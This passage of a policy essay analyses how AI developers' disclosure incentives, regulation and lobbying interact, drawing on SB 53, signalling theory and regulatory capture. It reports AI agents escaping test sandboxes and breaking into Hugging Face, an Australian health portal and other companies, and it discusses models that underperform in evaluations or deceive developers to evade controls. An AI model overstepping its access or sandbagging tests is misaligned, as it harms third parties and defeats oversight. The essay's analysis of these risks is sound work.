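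In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) found another obstacle: outsiders may not know whether a firm has the information. Suppose half of all developers have never run the relevant test, so they have nothing to reveal, and their models are as varied as everyone else's. Developers that tested and found 10, 20 or 30 still disclose. Those that found 40 or 50 stay silent, and the regulator can't tell them from developers that haven't tested. It therefore gives every silent developer the group's average of about 34 days, which is less than the 40 or 50 the dangerous models warrant.

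Dye's obstacle seems especially important for AI, because officials who have never seen a model often can't tell which tests its developer has run on it. A more basic problem is that unraveling requires a regulator to treat silence as bad news and act on it, and the voluntary process under Executive Order 14409 doesn't oblige officials to do either.

### Boasting to customers, reassuring regulators

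In the example, developers have only one audience, and it prefers a lower number. Real developers also have customers and investors, who want more capable models. A developer has a reason to exaggerate its models' capabilities when the business it would gain is worth more than the cost of the regulation it would attract, and to understate them when the regulation would cost more.

If the law sets a threshold, whether a developer gains more by overstating or understating a model's capability depends on how close the model is to it. Suppose any model that scores at least 70 out of 100 on a hacking test needs a long review. A developer whose model scores 50 can claim 55 without attracting a review. A developer whose model scores 72 has the strongest reason to understate, because reporting three points fewer would avoid the review. At 90, no plausible understatement would bring the score below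 70, so the developer may as well advertise it. Understatement should therefore be most common just above the threshold.

A developer could also exaggerate some of a model's abilities and understate others. For example, it could exaggerate the model's skill at coding, which many customers pay for, and understate its skill at designing pathogens, which few legitimate customers pay for. However, a claim of great general ability may make officials suspicious about both.

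Anthropic's published figures loosely fit this pattern. The company advertised a large rise in code output but cautiously worded its claim about the overall pace of research. But the two figures measure different things, and a company determined to hide the difference would be unlikely to have let METR read its private report.

### What other industries did

Volkswagen is the best-established example of a company fitting its product's behavior to a regulator's test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the carmaker of installing software in its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found unusually high emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable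 measuring equipment.

An AI developer trying to avoid a capability threshold would want the opposite distortion, a model that does less in the test than it can do elsewhere. That is harder to expose, because a tester who fails to get a model to hack hasn't proved that it can't, whereas the road measurements did prove that the cars polluted. The researchers could also obtain Volkswagen's cars without the company's help, but outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them.

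Volkswagen's engineers knew the official test procedure in detail. A developer would find it harder to fit a model to the US government's classified hacking benchmark, but independent researchers can't repeat that test to check the result. No AI developer has been publicly shown to have programmed a model to fail a regulator's test. Known examples from consumer technology include inflated test results. Kovařík and colleagues mention smartphones whose software boosts performance during common benchmarks.

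Companies can also influence what anyone finds out in the first place. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four kinds of harmful practice:

- **Information generation** means influencing which research people do and how they do it. An AI developer might fund studies of its model's benefits but none of its possible misuse.
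- **Information visibility** means controlling who sees the results, inside the company as well as outside.
- **Perceived credibility** concerns how people interpret and trust the evidence. A developer might dispute the methods of any outsider who reports a problem.
- **Information acknowledgment** covers ways of avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk, for example by never recording a conclusion that everyone in the room has reached.

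If engineers keep a result from the executives who sign a company's report, those executives may sincerely state something untrue. A company can also delay its legal duties by not acknowledging a problem, because a reporting deadline often starts when the company discovers it. The historical parallels show what to look for in AI, but not how common these practices are there.

### The first year of SB 53

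California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to disclose safety information since January 1, 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, a large developer must publish its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others. If it materially changes its safety framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) adds that a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

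About a year after the law passed, Ziosi and colleagues wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that California still needed to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents and to strengthen the state's capacity to evaluate models. Their report is a guide to implementing the law, so it is better evidence of what the law lacks than of how candid companies have been.

Outsiders can read the published frameworks and risk assessments but see very little of what companies tell the state. Incident reports are confidential, and the public gets only an annual summary that combines them. The summary will be hard to interpret because SB 53 leaves out many incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, published with recommendations for amending SB 53, points out that three of the law's four categories of reportable incidents require physical harm or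 a catastrophe. The theft of a model's weights, for instance, counts only if it causes death or injury. The fourth category, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI concludes that the law often won't cover an agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company.

Legislators deliberately limited certain categories of reportable incidents to those that result in harm, through amendments recorded in a California State Assembly analysis. Many break-ins could therefore occur in a year with few reports.

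Even when an incident qualifies, the developer only has to give the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. The required summaries of risks from internal models cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out. LawAI warns that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. A developer that does this may not have broken any rule.

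SB 53 also includes no systematic check on whether published statements are true. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation expected enforcement to depend on press reports, insiders' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The most informative check so far on a developer's published risk report is METR's review of Anthropic, which the company invited.

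A company can respond to a disclosure law by publishing very little, as happened under an earlier California law on training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes OpenAI's response as a short document with high-level statements, including one that the company also uses synthetic data. Readers learn almost nothing from it about which data went into which model. The paper points out that a disclosure can be published without achieving its purpose, and this applies equally to SB 53.

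California has since accused OpenAI of something closer to a false statement. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face intrusion. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as saying that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of agents escaping their test environment while telling the public that its tests had strict controls and constant oversight. If OpenAI knew about the escapes, its assurances were false statements, but if it overlooked them, its monitoring was weak. The company replied that it had been transparent since the incident and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

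### Incidents that came to light late

Three incidents in 2026 show how much the time between discovery and disclosure can vary.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July | By July 21 | July 21, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 23, from the prime minister |
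| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | Late July | September 18, after a press report |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from documents released in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed the agency responsible for the portal on September 10, Australian time, 83 days after the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days, from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.

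OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done for about eight of those twelve weeks. That would be a failure of monitoring, and only the last four weeks or so count as late disclosure. OpenAI's explanation for the delay may be partly procedural. On September 16 it published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, which puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. That would explain a delay in telling the public better than a delay in telling the victim, who needed to fix the flaw. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Sam Altman had acknowledged OpenAI's protocols were not good enough.

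The government was slow too. OpenAI emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days later. Albanese wanted to know why the government's systems hadn't detected the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

None of these documents shows that OpenAI delayed disclosure to avoid regulation. The delay still affected what governments knew. When US senators were negotiating a bill on frontier models in early September, it was not yet public that an OpenAI agent had entered a foreign government's system. Australia, which plans AI safety legislation for 2027, began its official review about three months after the incident occurred.

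Google's case allows a more direct comparison because several developers got the same warning. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, had accidentally given their models internet access. Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Irregular notified all the affected labs in late July. Anthropic disclosed its intrusions that month and Meta in August, but Google did not confirm Gemini's until September 18, after a *Wall Street Journal* report. All three are American companies subject to much the same laws, so regulation alone can't easily explain why Google took about seven weeks longer than Anthropic.

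In ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google gives as its reason that its safety checks worked as intended, since Gemini stopped by itself in each case, whereas Anthropic's Claude had continued after realizing that it was accessing real companies. The difference is relevant, but relying on it left Google to judge how serious its own incident was. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Google says it told the authorities and the three companies but does not say when. If it told the relevant regulator promptly, the public learned late, but Google did not conceal the incident in the sense that matters for regulation.

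The Hugging Face disclosure was the fastest of the three and the one OpenAI had the least chance of avoiding. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* recounts that Hugging Face had detected the attack and announced it a week earlier. The Australian agency, by contrast, hadn't noticed its breach. Dye's argument would predict this difference, because silence is safer when nobody else knows that a company has something to reveal. But two incidents can't establish the pattern, and OpenAI did eventually tell the agency about the breach.

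### Does regulation cause concealment or reduce it?

Critics of strict rules argue that developers will hide what a model can do if regulation burdens them for having a capable one. Supporters of mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection expect these measures to reduce concealment by making it riskier. The two claims concern different features of a law. A review that applies only to models scoring above a threshold penalizes developers for high scores, while a reporting duty penalizes them for hiding those scores.

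There is little public evidence for the first claim. In the Gemini case, differences in regulation don't explain the differences in timing. In the Medicare case, fear of new rules is a possible explanation, but so are embarrassment and a slow procedure. The best argument for the claim is theoretical, and it applies to reporting duties as well as to burdens on capability.

In the example where half the developers haven't tested, a developer that tests can reveal a good result and stay quiet about a bad one, so it can expect an average delay of about 26 days, compared with 34 if it doesn't test. If the law requires developers to report the results of any test they run, but doesn't require them to test, a silent developer must be one that hasn't tested, and it faces the overall average delay of 30 days. A developer that tests and reports can also expect 30 days on average, so testing no longer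 shortens the expected delay. Matthews and Postlewaite identified this effect for product quality in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). A reporting rule that ends selective reporting can therefore encourage weak testing, unless the law also requires thorough tests.

Limited evidence suggests that mandatory reporting helps. Before SB 53, disclosure depended largely on developers' voluntary commitments. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records that Anthropic committed to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones, while Google DeepMind only "aims to" share information about certain risks. A legal duty would at least make such disclosures compulsory.

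The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion, but not about an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI attributes the omission at least partly to uncertainty about what the law covers. The Act defines a serious incident in terms of death, damage to infrastructure or property, and breaches of fundamental rights, and only non-binding guidance extends this to serious cyberattacks. If LawAI is right, a clearer duty would have led OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident too. But OpenAI may have reported the Hugging Face intrusion only because it was already public.

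A duty to disclose also needs a penalty large enough to deter violations. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Even a company at the law's $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in more than that each day, about $1.4 million. A developer that expected a truthful report to delay a launch by a week might profit from withholding it, even if the state was certain to find out. Damage to its reputation and lawsuits under other laws could outweigh that profit.

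Whistleblowers can reveal results that a developer never reported, but SB 53 doesn't protect every employee equally. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that the new protections cover staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, while older law protects any employee who reports a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team would therefore have some protection for revealing a missing incident report, but not for revealing a danger that breaks no law, such as an alarming test result that the company had no duty to disclose.

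LawAI's proposed amendments address several of these weaknesses. They would require developers to report observable events, such as a model getting around its controls, whether or not harm followed, and to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. For the EU, LawAI suggests shielding companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do, so that they have less reason to hide them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of what developers should disclose about the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of their internal models.

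OpenAI has also asked for part of this. It wants SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach other organizations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a rule might have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to notice the Medicare intrusion, but not the four weeks it then took to tell anyone in Australia. Illinois will go further in 2028, when its new law starts requiring annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Auditors could ask which tests a developer chose not to run, while SB 53 leaves that question to the developer.

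## How developers influence the rules they will face

OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53 is one of many attempts by developers to influence the laws that will apply to them. Developers also produce much of the evidence that governments react to. A legislator who wonders whether AI is speeding up AI research has little evidence beyond what the companies publish, and one of those companies may already have drafted a bill on the subject.

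A developer's publication can both warn about AI and advertise the developer's product. When Anthropic announced that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code, it presented the figure as a sign that people's role in building AI was shrinking. According to Scientific American, it also raised the idea of a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development. But Anthropic sells Claude as a programming tool, and customers could take the same figure as proof that it works.

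### Why a worried developer would want a law

A developer is often the first to notice a danger in its models, but acting on it alone can be expensive. Suppose two developers would each gain $7 billion if both slowed down, and $5 billion if neither did, because accidents would be more common. If only one slowed down, it would gain $2 billion and its rival $9 billion. Each does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast. A law that slowed both would gain each of them $2 billion more.

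If developers face choices like these, a company can sincerely ask for limits while it continues to race. OpenAI makes roughly this argument about its September pause. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. Rivals kept developing AI that autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

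### Why alarm might pay

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that he thought Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern.

The accusation is stronger without the claim that companies are faking their concern. A company can believe that AI is dangerous and still prefer remedies that hurt its rivals more than itself. Its warnings will also suggest to customers and investors that its models are unusually powerful.

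The leading US developers have commercial reasons to want such remedies. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones in September. Many open-weight models are Chinese, and they are often cheaper to use. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, calls the timing of the appeals for a slowdown "very suspicious", although she thinks the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones.

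Compliance costs could also protect large companies from smaller competitors. A testing program that costs $20 million a year takes 0.04% of the revenue of a developer that earns $50 billion, and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Open-weight developers would have particular trouble meeting a duty to monitor users and cut off dangerous ones, because they can't do either once people have downloaded the model.

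### When an action reveals what a company believes

Economists have a standard way to judge whether an action is good evidence of private beliefs. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who can't tell which applicants are productive. If education is harder for less productive people, it may be worthwhile only for the productive ones, and a degree will then identify them even if they learned nothing useful. This works only because education is harder for one group than the other, so a signal that is equally difficult or expensive for everyone reveals nothing, even if it is very expensive.

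A developer's delay could work in the same way. Let $B$ be what a developer gains if outsiders believe that it takes danger seriously, and let $w$ be the length of the delay in weeks. Let $c_s$ be the weekly cost to a developer that really is worried and $c_i$ the weekly cost to one that isn't. Only the worried developer will delay if

$$c_s w < B < c_i w.$$

Suppose a week's delay costs either developer $200 million in lost sales and lost lead. The worried developer expects the extra safety work to save it $120 million a week in accidents, so its net cost is $80 million a week. A six-week delay then costs the worried developer $480 million and the other $1.2 billion. If $B$ is $600 million, only the worried one delays. If both companies are about to sell shares to the public, and this raises $B$ to $1.5 billion, both would delay for six weeks. Outsiders could then tell them apart only by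 a delay of more than seven and a half weeks.

### Who gains from a rule

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few companies with a great deal at stake can organize more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. An industry may, for example, want protection from newcomers. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

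This theory, known as regulatory capture, is about who pays for a rule and who benefits, so a company can capture its regulator even if it sincerely believes in the rule it supports. The most informative case is a company that supports a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals, because neither advertising nor protection from competition easily explains that support.

### Amodei's essays and the delayed training run

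In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies and governments coordinate to slow AI development while safety measures catch up. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, he warned that AI agents acting together might seize "the entire internet" in the next six months to a year.

His second essay, on November 30, described what a law should contain. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he wants mandatory tests by government agencies or organizations they license. He also wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety.

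Essays take little effort to write, so they are weak signals by Spence's standard. The actions Amodei announced in the second essay are better evidence. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

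The training delay probably did cost Anthropic something, but Scripps News reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety projects and to build computer systems that better protect its models' weights from theft. An unworried company might have wanted much of the same work, since any company would want to protect such a valuable asset. This lowers $c_i$ in the inequality and makes the delay less informative.

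Outsiders also can't check the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule, but adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The delay is probably real, because a false statement in an S-1 carries legal risk. The filing is also a more convincing signal than the essay, because Anthropic was about to ask investors for money when it warned them in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue.

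Anthropic's earlier restraint with Mythos was easier to verify than the training delay. From April, the public knew the company had a model it wasn't selling generally. Amodei later wrote that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of its lead of several months. By contrast, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, while it was preparing the training delay. The delay affects a product that customers wouldn't have seen for some time anyway.

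### The share price on November 30

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the second essay came out, but this is only weak evidence that talking about danger is profitable.

Tech Trenches reports that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. The shares had risen only about 7% in the morning, so more than half of the gain came later. Index buying would produce that pattern, though the pattern doesn't prove that index buying was the cause. Investors had also been able to read about the training delay in the S-1 since October 26. News also came out on November 30 that Anthropic's unreleased models had helped develop an algorithm relevant to new encryption standards, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

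Anthropic's stock was also volatile and had begun trading only 11 days earlier. The company's valuation had reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, so a large daily move needs no special explanation.

Even if the essay caused the entire rise, investors might have expected either fewer accidents or rules that would hamper Anthropic's competitors. The share prices of smaller AI companies would be better evidence of which they expected. If investors expected the rules to protect Anthropic from competition, those prices should have fallen on the same news.

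### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's lobbyists had shown members of Congress a draft bill before the second essay appeared. Politico revealed this on October 16, and the company confirmed it was circulating the draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the draft would write into law a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework covers developers of very large models only if they earn more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

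These thresholds would spare small companies, which is evidence against a simple charge of regulatory capture. The spending test would also cover a rich developer that sells nothing, which the revenue test in California's SB 53 does not. Medium-sized rivals would be worse off. A company with $600 million in revenue would spend 3.3% of it on the $20 million testing program. Anthropic had supported a similar division between large and small developers in September 2025, when it endorsed SB 53. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* notes that the law was meant to avoid burdening smaller providers.

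The draft's limits on government power fit Stigler's theory better. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other agency could halt its development, release or internal use.

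The draft appears to rule out orders like the one that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June, so Anthropic was asking Congress to limit a power that officials had just used against it. The limit could still be good policy, since a judge might have demanded better evidence for the June order. But it would protect every large developer, and the public would bear the risk if a judge acted too slowly.

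Under the AI safety bill Anthropic has pitched to US lawmakers, outside evaluators would examine each developer and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. If developers could also choose their evaluators, lenient ones might attract more business. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock, who called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

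Anthropic's position on state laws is harder to interpret. In June it wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The October draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei's November essay, in which he wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas".

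The three statements can be reconciled, since the draft overrode state law on only a few subjects and Anthropic may have thought its own bill was strong enough to justify that. But the emphasis changed after Democrats, who mostly oppose overriding state law, won both chambers of Congress. Amodei may have changed his mind about the danger, or Anthropic may have adjusted its request to what the next Congress would accept. Public essays can't show which happened, because either would have led to the same essay, but private drafts from before and after the election would help.

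### Pachocki's shared limits

OpenAI has proposed limits that developers would agree among themselves. On November 22 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is also called cross-entropy loss. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

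where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower number means better predictions.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation set, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI saw powerful hacking and mathematical abilities emerge as scores fell below 0.8. Pachocki expects more to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to promise not to pass an agreed level until they can monitor their models better, for example with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

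OpenAI gave up some advantage by publishing the scores, which makes publication a more credible signal. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores show competitors where OpenAI stands, and thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing them anyway. But good scores also impress investors, so a developer that is ahead loses less by publishing than one that is behind. Outsiders also can't yet verify the scores, because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

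The limits could favor OpenAI or its rivals, depending on where developers set the first one. Suppose OpenAI's best model scored 0.72 and a rival's scored 0.78, where lower is better. A limit at 0.70 would soon stop OpenAI and give the rival time to catch up. A limit at 0.75 that exempted existing models would hold the rival back and preserve OpenAI's lead. OpenAI's support for the 0.70 limit would be good evidence of sincerity, while its support for the 0.75 limit would look like regulatory capture. Pachocki has named neither a limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

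A common limit would also require developers to measure their models in the same way. Microsoft's AI chief says that different developers' scores aren't directly comparable, and Pachocki accepts that comparing them is difficult. A developer close to the limit would have reason to choose a test set on which its model predicts badly.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeated the proposal on November 30. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it differs from Amodei's mainly in who decides. OpenAI would rely on an agreement among developers, while Amodei wants a law. The OpenAI essay doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments shouldn't let the companies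 form a "safety cartel". His worry applies more to a private agreement than to a law, which legislators can amend and courts can review.

### Zuckerberg's objection

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes a coordinated slowdown but accepts that a company may sometimes need to slow down on its own (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He argues that each developer already has an incentive to be careful, because users won't want agents that disobey them and companies are liable for harm. Meta delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to wait.

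If Zuckerberg is right, the example of the two developers overstates how much a developer loses by acting alone. Meta's experience is limited evidence for that, because its advertising business can support it during a delay. A developer that depends on AI sales has more to lose. Liability also has limits, since it deters a company only from causing harm that courts can trace to it and that it could afford to pay for.

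Zuckerberg has commercial interests too. A company trying to catch up benefits from being free to move quickly, and strict rules might restrict open-weight models like those Meta has published. Since both sides have something to gain, motives are a poor reason to dismiss only one of them. Zuckerberg does support independent evaluators, and he says Meta will devote most of its computing power to products for people rather than to recursive self-improvement. That promise would be much more credible if Meta let outsiders verify how it allocates its computing power.

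### Promises under pressure

Voluntary commitments depend on competition and on the laws that companies expect. Let $K$ be what a developer loses by keeping a promise, $R$ the damage to its reputation from breaking it, and $L$ the cost of any stricter law that a broken promise would provoke. The developer has a commercial reason to keep the promise only while

$$K \le R + L.$$

Faster rivals raise $K$. A legislature that seems ready to act raises $L$.

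Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, once required the company to temporarily weaken a model or postpone its release if it lacked safeguards for the danger level the model had reached. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) recounts how the company held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 because staff feared it could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic was finishing a large funding round at the time. After almost a week of tests, staff found the model less capable than they had feared, and the company released it.

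Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to *What’s Happening Now*, the new version commits Anthropic to transparency and safety efforts that match its rivals', but constrains the company much less than the old one did.

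The inequality offers a plausible explanation. A company that paused would now lose more to its competitors, and Trump administration officials were still dismissing the risks of AI, so a company had little reason to fear that a weaker promise would lead to a stricter law. Amodei had anticipated something similar in June 2025. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* summarizes his argument that companies might become less willing to disclose risks as their models grew more powerful, so legislation might be needed to keep them disclosing those risks.

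Nine months after weakening its pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run, though the new policy may not have required it to. The company was evidently still willing to slow down, but it had kept that decision for itself. This makes its behavior harder for governments to predict, and they cannot rely much on a promise that a company can rewrite.

Competition can also spread commitments. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies often then take an interest in those practices. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit outside evaluators, but thezvi observes that neither company has delivered the full "employee-like access" it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

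### Does the White House Accord replace a law?

The accord that Trump signed with AI companies on September 29 could reduce the pressure for legislation or prepare the way for it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

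The argument that the accord forestalls a law rests on its contents and timing. It lets companies say they already submit to audits, but gives no one the power to block a model. Meta could sign it even though Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Senate negotiations on a binding law had stalled by the day the accord was signed, though the senators' disagreements predated it. Members of Congress introduced more bills in November, so if the companies hoped the accord would end the demand for legislation, it hasn't done so.

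Developers' voluntary practices can shape later laws. Before California's SB 53 required large developers to publish safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies for testing their models and disclosing risks. Legislators could point to those policies as proof that the requirement was practical. The policies also influenced the content of the law, which required something the companies already did. Audits under the accord could have a similar effect by training auditors and establishing methods that Congress could later make compulsory.

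Developers may change a practice once it becomes a legal duty. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its own policy. A company that does this can promise the state the minimum and keep its more ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy that it can revise.

Two months after Anthropic signed the accord, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for risk assessments that cover internal models, so Anthropic, at least, hasn't treated the accord as a substitute for a law. If other signatories cite their audits next year as a reason to reject mandatory ones, that would be evidence that they signed to forestall legislation. The accord will have been a step toward legislation if they instead help write its audit standards into a statute and accept penalties for failing to meet them.

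### Costs that only a sincere company would accept

A mandatory wait before new models work on their successors would be hardest on the developers that rely most on AI in their research. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is one of them, although no comparable review of its rivals exists. Amodei's support for such a wait is therefore among the best evidence that he means what he says. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic's lobbyists also asked for the wait in private. Baker Botts and CNA mention no waiting period in their accounts of the October draft.

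The companies' support for tighter controls on chip exports to China is less informative about their motives. Amodei backs three bills that would tighten them, and OpenAI reportedly supports controls too. These rules would mostly burden Chinese rivals, as the capture theory predicts, but a company that feared Chinese military uses of AI would also want them. Positions on open-weight models would be better evidence. A developer concerned only with the most dangerous capabilities should be willing to exempt open-weight models that fall well short of them. A developer that wants to require costly licenses for models its own products surpassed years ago is probably trying to limit competition.

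Anthropic's January decision will be another test. Outsiders will learn little if the company begins pretraining on schedule, because they can't judge whether its safety work was sufficient. If it extends the delay while Google and OpenAI release stronger models, the sacrifice will be larger and much harder to explain as publicity. Outside evaluators could make the decision more reliable evidence by recording the planned start date and safety conditions in advance, then publishing whether Anthropic kept to them.

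## When the whole loop slows or speeds up AI progress

Regulation can slow AI progress directly, for instance by limiting training. It can also speed progress up if it leads developers to keep their best AI models in-house and this helps their research. Whether the loop as a whole slows or speeds up progress depends on which effect is larger. Nobody has measured either effect well, but a few equations show which quantities to compare.

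### Three equations

Let $C$ be true capability in benchmark points and $R$ the strictness of regulation. Let $H$ be the part of the internal-public gap that regulation causes, also in points. Suppose that

$$H = hR, \qquad R = k(C - H), \qquad \text{growth per quarter} = g + aH - bR.$$

In the first equation, stricter rules widen the gap. The second equation is a policy reaction function whose only input is visible capability, $C - H$. In the third, capability would grow by $g$ points a quarter without rules. The gap adds to that growth, and stricter rules reduce it.

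Putting $hR$ in place of $H$ in the second equation gives $R = k(C - hR)$, and therefore

$$R = \frac{kC}{1+kh}, \qquad \text{growth per quarter} = g + (ah - b)R.$$

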